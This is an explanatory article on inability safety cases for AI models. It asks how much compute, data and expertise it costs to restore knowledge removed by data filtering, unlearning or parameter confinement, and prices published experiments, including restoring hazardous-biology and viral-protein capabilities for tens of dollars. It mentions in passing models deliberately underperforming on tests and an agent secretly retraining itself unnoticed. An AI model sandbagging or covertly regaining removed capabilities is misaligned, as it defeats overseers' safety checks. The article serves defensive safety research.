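# Inability safety cases that rest on the cost of regaining a removed capability

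## What is an inability safety case, and what does removing knowledge change?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice comes from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and it has since spread to aviation, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Older regimes mostly required a manufacturer to show that it had followed the design rules, whereas a safety case requires it to show that the risk is low enough.

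Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, write that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. They break a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In their sketch of a case for a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which learns from enormous quantities of text), the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, declined to set a numerical objective, arguing that nobody could yet evaluate such risks reliably.

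Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and Google DeepMind has published one. It contains the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend, because it lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation needed to do so. The practice is still new. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the document in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as research.

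### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Much of the field takes its vocabulary from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the system could not cause the harm even with all safeguards removed, just as an infant robber who cannot walk yet could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, measures around the system, such as monitoring, prevent the harm, as jail stops the robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm and tries to show that it reliably will not, like a robber who does not steal. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth type, deference, in which people accept the word of AI advisers that have proved credible, but they expect it to matter only once systems are too complex for people to judge. Inability is the simplest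 of these to argue, and Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, often without stating the argument explicitly.

Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard structure. A red team, which is a group of experts playing the attacker, first lists strategies that would lead to the harm, assuming the system has no restrictions. If the harm is biological weapons, one strategy might be a terrorist asking a chatbot for a detailed recipe. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategy either. For example, a proxy task might be to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development.

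The developer then has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks, and that it still fails after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The safety case depends mostly on this step. A poor score alone proves little, since a model can do much better with a different prompt, and a more advanced one might deliberately underperform. So the red team solves the tasks itself, trains the model on its solutions and tests it again. If the model still fails, the developer needs reason to believe that the fine-tuning was done well. The model might have failed because there was too little data or the optimisation went wrong, or it could have reached the answer by a route that the red team's solutions did not contain.

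The inability also has to last for the whole deployment window, the period that the case covers. The system may learn from use during that time. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that picks up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Other people may also modify the system on purpose. The red team, meanwhile, has to be about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies, which is hard to prove. For these reasons, the developer should demonstrate a margin of safety by showing that the system fails both the dangerous task and much easier versions of it.

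All this is meant to hold even if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and remove every filter, which is the worst case for a developer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines the claim as a model's inability to cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The paper also offers refusal training as support for the claim. That cannot be right, because refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and more training can undo it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss further and brought its refusals close to zero while leaving its abilities intact.

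Taken literally, though, "regardless" is too strong for any model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this sufficiently onerous. In practice, people who write inability arguments limit how much retraining the argument covers. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for additional training of about 10% of the original training compute, and they call for a new safety case once someone exceeds it. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for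 computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Inability arguments therefore assumed a limit on an attacker's resources from the start, but nobody had to examine that limit closely while models were weak.

### Three ways to take knowledge out

Knowledge removal covers any method that leaves a model without certain knowledge, and the methods differ mainly in when the developer intervenes.

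The earliest method is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer runs keyword lists or small classifier models over the text before training and deletes whatever they flag, so that the model never learns from it. Most frontier developers do a basic version of this, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Casper and colleagues cite a filter that took less than 1% of the compute of the training run it served, but filtering accurately is harder. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the hazardous-biology classifier from that same work caught 98% of the hazardous material, but that fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and that filtering removed over 8% of the training data. Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, and Wallace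 and colleagues found its biology scores about where they would have expected them without the cut.

Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove some of its knowledge. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less probable, usually with a second term in the objective to preserve everything else. Another method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever it processes hazardous text. Either method may not delete any knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite work that attributes much of the effect of representation misdirection to the injected noise rather than to any loss of knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing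 it, and report growing evidence that unlearning, though meant to remove capabilities, can leave latent traces that re-emerge later.

The remaining method trains the unwanted knowledge into a reserved set of parameters and then deletes them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the technique, which controls which parts of a network each piece of training data may change. Shilov and colleagues tried a version on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. In each block of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. Text labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved parameters, and the model trained on part of the English text with those parameters switched off. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The appeal is that the method tolerates labelling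 mistakes, because unlabelled Spanish text still changed mostly the reserved parameters.

That version has to be in place during the model's initial training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer of such a model holds many sub-networks ("experts"), and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Jin, Ma and colleagues add new experts, train only those on hazardous text, steer such text towards them, and remove the new experts before release. Some hazardous knowledge stays in the rest of the model, so they finish with a light round of unlearning. The developer can keep the full model for authorised researchers.

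Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases because developers test only the finished product. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the safety argument. Filtering training data in particular answers this criticism, because developers decide during development what the model will never read.

### From "cannot" to "cannot unless someone pays"

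Suppose a developer filters virology out of a model's training data. The model then scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test about dangerous pathogens, which is no better than guessing and well below the danger threshold of 50%. A graduate student downloads the model and trains it on published papers for a day using a rented server, and its score rises to 65%. These numbers are invented, but experiments have repeatedly produced the same pattern, though the resources needed varied widely.

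Clymer and colleagues require that the model fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, but whether it fails depends on how much fine-tuning is done. A model might still fail after an hour of fine-tuning but pass after a day, which would defeat the argument. The safety case should therefore make only the weaker claim that the model cannot regain the removed capability unless someone spends C. C is the reacquisition cost, the least compute, data, skill and time that someone must spend to restore the capability.

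Clymer and colleagues seem to have seen the difficulty, since they classify unlearning (in which they include filtering) under control rather than inability. The developer removes the facts, keeps checking whether the system has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. They rate the maximum strength of such an argument as weak to moderate, partly because many harmful strategies, such as talking people into helping, need no special facts. The classification makes sense for a hosted model, which runs only on servers its provider controls, but not for an open-weight model, because the developer can't check or erase anything after release. For an open-weight model, removal can support a safety case only as an inability argument that includes the cost of regaining the capability.

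The cost of making a model dangerous covers different things depending on why the model fails. Some models lack general ability. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and giving it virology papers would not change that. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss was also of this type. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI had filtered some of the training data, but the argument rested on what the model could not do after fine-tuning. To make a weak model dangerous, an attacker has to improve its general ability, which costs roughly as much as building a better model.

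A capable model with a gap in its knowledge can already reason, follow a technical paper and plan an experiment, so an attacker has to supply only the missing knowledge, which may be in a public library. The model may not even need all of it. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as particular facts, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, and they warn that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces that nobody removed. A weak model and a model with a gap can perform the same on the proxy tasks until someone retrains them. The margin of safety is therefore a distance in task difficulty for the weak model, but for the model with a gap it is the money, data and time needed to regain the capability.

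Developers still have a strong reason to want the second argument, because the first will stop holding as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate ordinary inability arguments as weak in scalability, since a system able to do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. They rate unlearning as strong in scalability because some plans are impossible without certain facts, however capable the planner is. By 2025 OpenAI was already treating one of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

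Whether a given C is high enough depends on who would have to pay it. A developer can make one of three claims:

- The cost exceeds any plausible attacker's budget, where the attacker is a person or organisation that holds a copy of the weights, by download or by theft.
- The cost exceeds what a deployed agent could spend unnoticed, where the agent is the AI system itself, acting on its own over many steps and diverting computing time or money, together with all its copies, from its assigned work.
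- The provider would detect an attempt to pay the cost, where the one paying could be a customer with access to fine-tuning, an employee or the agent, so long as the retraining happens on systems the provider can watch.

The detection claim relies on monitoring, so it is partly a control argument. The developer can make this claim only while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer has to base the case on the attacker's budget.

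## How is the cost of regaining a removed capability measured?

All three claims compare the reacquisition cost C with a budget, so a developer has to express C in the same units as the budget. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell et al., 2022) proposed training models to resist harmful reuse and split the cost of overcoming that resistance into compute, data and talent. Researchers have since measured compute closely but have hardly measured data or talent.

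Even compute is measured in several units. Papers most often report training steps, which are updates of the model's parameters, but a step can cover any amount of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text out of a language model's training data and then retrained the model on such text for up to 10,000 steps of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did something similar with viral proteins and models that read protein sequences, but each of their steps covered 262,144 tokens, eight times as many.

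Token counts solve that problem, but each token takes more computation to process in a bigger model. Counting arithmetic operations corrects for model size, and operations convert into chip-hours and then into money. Elapsed time needs its own figure because it depends on how many chips the attacker rents. Eight chips finish in roughly an eighth of the time one would take, for about the same price. A week's wait may not matter to someone with a stolen copy of the weights, but it probably would to an agent retraining itself in secret.

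### From tokens to dollars

The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* put 305 million tokens through a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

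6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Maiwald and colleagues then assume an Nvidia H100 chip, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No training run reaches the peak, so they assume 34% of it, or about 336 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the attack takes about 37,500 seconds (10.4 hours) on one chip and costs about $42 at $4 an hour.

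The estimate is rough, but the error hardly matters at this scale. The formula omits part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which would add about 8% here. The 34% is cautious, since engineers have measured 38% to 43% in large training runs. Model size affects the cost far more. The same number of tokens would cost about 420 dollars on a 70-billion-parameter model.

The actual experiment provides a check on the cost. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, but don't make clear whether that was for one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues read it as all four and estimate that a full run took close to 10 chip-hours, which would cost 50 dollars at 5 dollars per chip-hour. If a single run took the whole 17 hours, it cost 170 dollars at the same rate.

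### What the computing bill leaves out

Forty-two dollars pays for one training run with the right settings, by someone who already has the training data and knows how to use it. Finding the right settings takes more runs. Henderson and colleagues let their simulated attacker try 50 combinations, which would cost about 2,100 dollars at this price, although a sensible attacker would test most of them on short runs. An attacker may also alter the model before training starts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery by the number of training updates after any such preparation, and notes that a claim about total compute has to state the compute used for preparation separately.

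Data may cost much more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 ready-made documents from WMDP, a project that tests models for knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker starting with nothing might spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and need a good deal of expert help. That would be hundreds of times the computing bill. The inference is loose, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions that an attacker doesn't need, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effectiveness. For other subjects, data is nearly free. Maiwald and colleagues left data out of their prices because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

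None of these experiments measures the cost of expertise. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, computing power and skill to run thousands more. If so, the cost of expertise keeps some people out altogether but doesn't rise with the length of the attack. A removal method that only lengthens the attack therefore raises the computing cost, which is usually the smallest part of C, but not the cost of expertise.

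### Restored to what level?

The measured cost also depends on the recovery criterion, the score at which the experimenter counts the capability as restored. Maiwald and colleagues stop at the first check where the retrained model does as well as the reference model, which is the same size and was trained the same way but without the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses the same target. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) instead sets a fixed target of 90% accuracy on the forgotten material. A safety case needs the cost of reaching the lowest level of capability at which the model gives dangerous help, which may not match either target.

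The reference model can be above or below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. An attacker who matches such a model may still have nothing dangerous, so the cost of matching it can be lower than the cost of doing harm. For a frontier model, the cost of matching it is probably higher than the cost of doing harm. If the unfiltered version is well above the danger level, the attacker doesn't need to recover all of its capability, and a developer who quotes the cost of a full recovery overstates the model's safety.

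The compute needed to regain a capability also depends on the test used to measure it. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations to match its reference model at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, but only 4.8 to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ to match it at predicting the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues give ranges because they tested the model only at intervals during retraining. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the compute needed to produce a dangerous model. Maiwald and colleagues write that benchmarks linking such scores to biological risk don't yet exist for models of this kind. The developer therefore has to choose a score that experts believe is safely below the danger level. Publishing the whole curve of score against compute helps, because a reviewer who would choose a different score can read off the compute needed to reach it.

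A model could raise a low score on a multiple-choice test by learning how the questions are written, without regaining the removed knowledge. Random guessing on the WMDP biology test scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which is most of the way to a 50% threshold. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

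The criterion should also require that the model still works. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, one unlearned model reached the 90% threshold within five passes over the retraining examples, but its accuracy on everything it was supposed to keep was 0%. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model largely keeps its general abilities. An attacker who wants help with a long and difficult project would presumably need those abilities too.

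Some experimenters instead fix the budget and report how much capability comes back. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, retrain every model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens. They work out what fraction of an ordinary model's training compute would have produced the same performance on the removed subject. This is a fair way to compare removal methods, but it doesn't measure the cost of regaining the capability. It shows only whether that cost is above or below the chosen budget, which is tiny here. One pass over those passages costs about five cents on a model with 5 billion parameters, by the formula above. Roland and colleagues say that this budget represents a limited adversary.

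### Why the test needs held-out questions

If an experimenter retrains a model on a set of questions and answers and then tests it on the same questions, a high score might mean that the model has regained its old knowledge or that it has memorised the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a relearning test that distinguishes between the two. They collected facts that a model knew and that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning when one event happened doesn't teach a model when another did, so any large improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

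Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on the same facts, both after retraining.

Retraining both models matters because practice with the question format can raise a score by itself. As a control, a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays was retrained on some of them. It scored at most 31% on the others, not far above guessing. For knowledge from the model's original training, recovery rates were at least 88% for the unlearning methods tested, so most of that knowledge had only been hidden.

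C depends on whether the knowledge is hidden or absent. If it is only hidden, the attacker can retrain on a few hundred facts and recover the rest without training on it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes this as reopening a common pathway, and finds that nobody can predict which facts will return. If the knowledge is absent, as after thorough filtering, the attacker has to supply all of it, so the amount of data needed grows with the size of the subject.

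A model that lacks the knowledge also needs a different test. The questions should cover material in the new training documents without appearing there themselves, since questions on unrelated facts would show only that the model hadn't learned what it wasn't taught. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this by retraining on scientific text and testing with separate questions. Whether the test questions appeared in training can decide the result. When Rosati and colleagues retrained one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on part of the WMDP biology test, it scored 58.5% on the questions it had trained on and 45.3% on the others. With a threshold of 50%, the capability would count as regained only if the model were tested on the questions it had trained on.

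Deeb and Roger are wary of using relearning time alone, because there is no reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate that knowledge was hidden rather than absent. This objection matters less for a safety case, since an attacker cares about the cost of regaining the capability, not whether the knowledge was still there. It still affects how far a reviewer should trust the measured cost, because hidden knowledge may be recoverable by a cheaper method that the experimenter didn't try.

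Deeb and Roger's test has gaps too. It only works with facts that are independent of one another, so it can't cover a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest. A method might also pass without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the network. And the test can make a method look better than it is if the experimenters taught the model the facts themselves. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, much lower than the same methods had on knowledge from the original training.

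### Ratios and absolute costs

Researchers often report resistance as a ratio. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after training, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives a similar figure for its largest models. Ratios can rank methods tested in the same way, but Hossain and colleagues point out that the field has no standard test. A safety case can use a ratio only after someone multiplies it by the price of regaining the capability under the comparison method.

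O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can consistently undo the older methods within several hundred training steps. At their batch size, 500 steps on the 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about 2 dollars in computing, and 10,000 steps cost about 45 dollars. The filter makes the attack about twenty times as expensive, but almost anyone can still afford it. If undoing the older methods had cost a million dollars, the same twentyfold increase would have put the attack out of reach of most criminals. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms.

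*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, meaning that its largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This ratio measures how little medicine the filtered model knows. It doesn't measure the compute an attacker would need to retrain the model, because the attacker would only have to teach it the missing medicine.

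Costs given as a share of the original training compute need the same conversion. For example, 0.1% of a training run is $10 if the run cost $10,000, and $100,000 if it cost $100 million.

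## What has it cost to restore removed knowledge in experiments?

The computing for relearning tests has cost between a few cents and about $120, among tests reported in enough detail to price. All of these tests used models with roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models that worry developers most. The prices below use the same formula and assumptions as before (an H100 chip running at 34% of its peak speed and renting for $4 an hour). Each covers a single run by someone who already has the data.

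### Deleting whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens from general web pages and then on 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more worked questions. The strong version of their filter deleted every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 biological terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak version did the same in the first stage, but in the second a small classifier reviewed each flagged document, which reduced the share deleted to 4.96%.

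On the full WMDP biology test, the unfiltered reference model scored 52.8% and the strongly filtered model scored 39.9%. On the 868 questions without shortcuts, they scored 43.2% and 34.7%. When the models couldn't see the answer options side by side, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so on this hardest measure the filter removed everything the test could detect. The weakly filtered model scored within two and a half points of the strongly filtered one on all three measures. But the reference model was also weak, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger model from Meta, scored 64.6% on the questions without shortcuts. An attacker who brought the strongly filtered model up to the reference model's level would have gained only 8 to 13 points.

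The attack consisted of four retraining runs. Two updated all of the model's parameters, and two trained a small set of added ones. Each run went twice through the WMDP documents on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues plot score against training steps and conclude that the filtered models resisted retraining for the full 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues say the same experiment shows that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance. This disagreement matters for a safety case because the longest run cost $42, which was enough to regain the capability if the models had caught up with the reference model by the end, but is less than the reacquisition cost if they were still well short of it.

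A cautious developer should assume that it was enough, or nearly enough. The curves average the four runs, but an attacker would keep only the best one, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could extract more from their models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

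O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model until its internal activity on hazardous text points in a direction unrelated to the original. The two methods did about equally well before any retraining. Filtering's tenfold advantage appeared only after retraining on biology text.

In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. An attacker therefore needs no biology data to defeat a model protected only by circuit breaking, and a well-meaning company could remove the protection by accident when fine-tuning the model on its own files. Restoring what filtering removed still requires biology data. Since data may cost far more than computing, this difference probably matters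 more than the tenfold difference in training steps.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of making the filtered models harder to restore, and neither achieved much. Adding circuit breaking helped against some other attacks, but improved resistance to retraining only slightly at most. They also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with wrong facts, subtly in one version and so thoroughly in the other that the text was close to nonsense, and added these documents to the last stage of training. Retraining then raised the model's multiple-choice scores a little more slowly, but on other measures the false documents were more likely to raise its scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

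Training one of these models took the developer about 15,600 chip-hours, or $62,500 at $4 an hour. Building and running the most expensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the computation, or roughly $520, which is about twelve times the cost of the longest attack. The $62,500 is a rough upper limit on what anyone would pay to restore a model, since they could train an unfiltered one of the same quality for that amount.

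### Deleting individual tokens

A document about farming may contain two sentences about disease, so a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the farming text or keep the medical text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a filter that works on single tokens instead. The goal was to remove medical knowledge while preserving the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one version, called loss masking, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input. The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each version, and others with document filtering.

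The paper is best known for a 7,000-fold slowdown, which came from token removal at the largest model size. Document filtering at the same size slowed learning about 30-fold. Both numbers measure how much the filtered model failed to learn, not the resources an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

The cost of restoring the knowledge comes from a separate experiment. The researchers retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the reference model. For each model they chose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that got there in the fewest steps, as a competent attacker would. They also retrained a model that had learned medicine and then gone through representation misdirection, the unlearning method that pushes internal activity towards random noise. At 1.8 billion parameters, the models needed the following amounts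 of retraining text, relative to the unlearned model:

| How the developer removed medicine | Retraining tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Token removal looked more than 200 times as strong as document filtering when measured by lost training efficiency (7,000 against 30), but undoing it took only about nine times as much text. A developer who used the first ratio in a safety case would overstate token removal's advantage more than twentyfold.

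A low score before retraining does not show that a capability will be hard to restore. The unlearned model started out substantially worse at medical text than any of the filtered models, yet it recovered first, and most of its improvement came almost immediately. The filtered models improved gradually, as expected of models learning the material for the first time.

The paper gives these results mainly as ratios and as shares of the original training compute, but its training setup also lets us estimate an upper limit on the price. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount considered optimal for its size. By the usual formula, training the 1.8-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about $1,300, so restoring its medical knowledge can't reasonably cost more than that, however large the ratio.

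### Confining the knowledge and then deleting it

Shilov and colleagues, who ran the Spanish stories experiment described above, also tested selective gradient masking, their method of confining knowledge to reserved parameters, on more realistic data. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. They compared masking with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict filter that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as the reference model.

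The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with representation misdirection, an unlearning method, needed 13 million. This cost about 46 cents each for masking and strict filtering, 43 cents for weak filtering and 7 cents for unlearning.

Masking was therefore seven times as resistant as unlearning but no more resistant than a strict filter. Its advantage is that it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology, though it needs about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The comparison between the two filters is less encouraging for developers, because deleting three further subject areas from the encyclopedia made biology only about 8% harder to restore.

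Distillation is another way to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. The developer first applies unlearning to a model and then trains a fresh one to imitate its outputs. The fresh model never sees the removed material, so in principle it lacks the knowledge and keeps no hidden traces of it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025) that reached conclusions about robust removal similar to their own, but with models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining. If each step covered as much text as in O'Brien and colleagues' own attack, 500 steps on a model of that size would cost about 16 cents. Passing that test shows that distillation works better than unlearning alone, but it is almost no evidence about whether anyone could afford to retrain the model for longer.

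Roland and colleagues tested modular pretraining, which also confines knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can remove, on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They used only a small, fixed amount of retraining, so their results can't show how much retraining full recovery would take.

### How large is filtering's advantage over unlearning?

Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning in these experiments, but by different amounts. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was a factor of 1.5 in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, about 6.5 for Shilov and colleagues' weak filter, and more than 10 in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

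Model size can't explain the spread by itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that unlearning loses its resistance faster than filtering as models grow, so filtering's advantage over unlearning should be larger in larger models. Yet the advantage was bigger in the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model than in the 1.8-billion-parameter medical one. The thoroughness of the filter seems a better explanation. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much rather than too little. An encyclopedia article usually keeps to one subject, so deleting the biology articles probably removes most of the biology. The medical filter was applied to ordinary web pages, where medicine is mixed in with other topics, and the researchers set its threshold to balance missed documents against wrongly deleted ones. Enough medicine may have remained for the model to learn part of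 the subject. This is a guess, and Shilov and colleagues' comparison of two filters gives it little support, since their strict filter was only about 8% harder to undo than their weak one.

The studies also used different unlearning methods, and Rosati and colleagues argue that part of filtering's advantage depends on how the weights happen to be written. A developer therefore can't assume that a factor of ten found in one experiment applies to another model. At these model sizes the factor would hardly matter, because ten times a few cents is still very little money.

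### Models of proteins and genomes

Some AI models process biological sequences instead of human language. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, for example, and developers often release them with open weights. Several developers have excluded virus data from training to prevent misuse. These models make good test cases because the excluded data is well defined and mostly available in public databases.

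Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.8% of the sequences. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, more so in larger models, but stayed about as good at predicting the rest. Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on viral proteins, checking every few hundred steps whether they had caught up with the reference model.

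All the models caught up with the reference model. Matching it at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins cost $47 to $79 at 3 billion parameters, about $14 to $15 at 650 million, about a dollar at 150 million, and less than 15 cents at the two smallest sizes. Restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations cost less, at $16 to $23 for the largest size and $2 to $4 for 650 million parameters.

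Even these figures may overstate the cost that matters, because the most expensive cases were the least worrying viruses. The $14 to $15 at 650 million parameters was for recovering performance on a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. For viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, the same model recovered for $4 to $6. For influenza A, and for viruses that infect humans but aren't on those lists, it had recovered by the first check, at a cost of less than $2. A safety case should quote the cost for the part of the subject that could do harm, because an average over the whole subject can hide it.

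The recovery was also deep enough to hold up under further training. Maiwald and colleagues trained both the restored 3-billion-parameter model and the reference model further on laboratory measurements of mutations. The two then performed almost equally well on viral proteins, while a filtered model that had not been restored did clearly worse. Restoring the viral knowledge slightly worsened the 650-million-parameter model's predictions for other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gap that the retraining closed.

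The filtered model regained part of the capability without any viral data. Training it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements unrelated to the training data. A developer who hopes to protect a model by restricting access to the removed data therefore has to account for what an attacker can do with the data that remains public.

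A commercial model of the same size would probably cost somewhat more to restore, because Maiwald and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the model family they copied, and the damage from filtering was still growing when they stopped. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could account for some of the differences between sizes.

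The other study concerns Evo 2, a model that reads DNA and whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) retrained the 7-billion-parameter version on such viruses. In one experiment, they used all but one species from a genus (a group of closely related species) and tested the model on the one left out. They did this once with papillomaviruses and once with herpes simplex viruses. Within 50 training steps, the model predicted the missing species about as confidently as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The retraining took 0.72 chip-hours and cost about $2.90.

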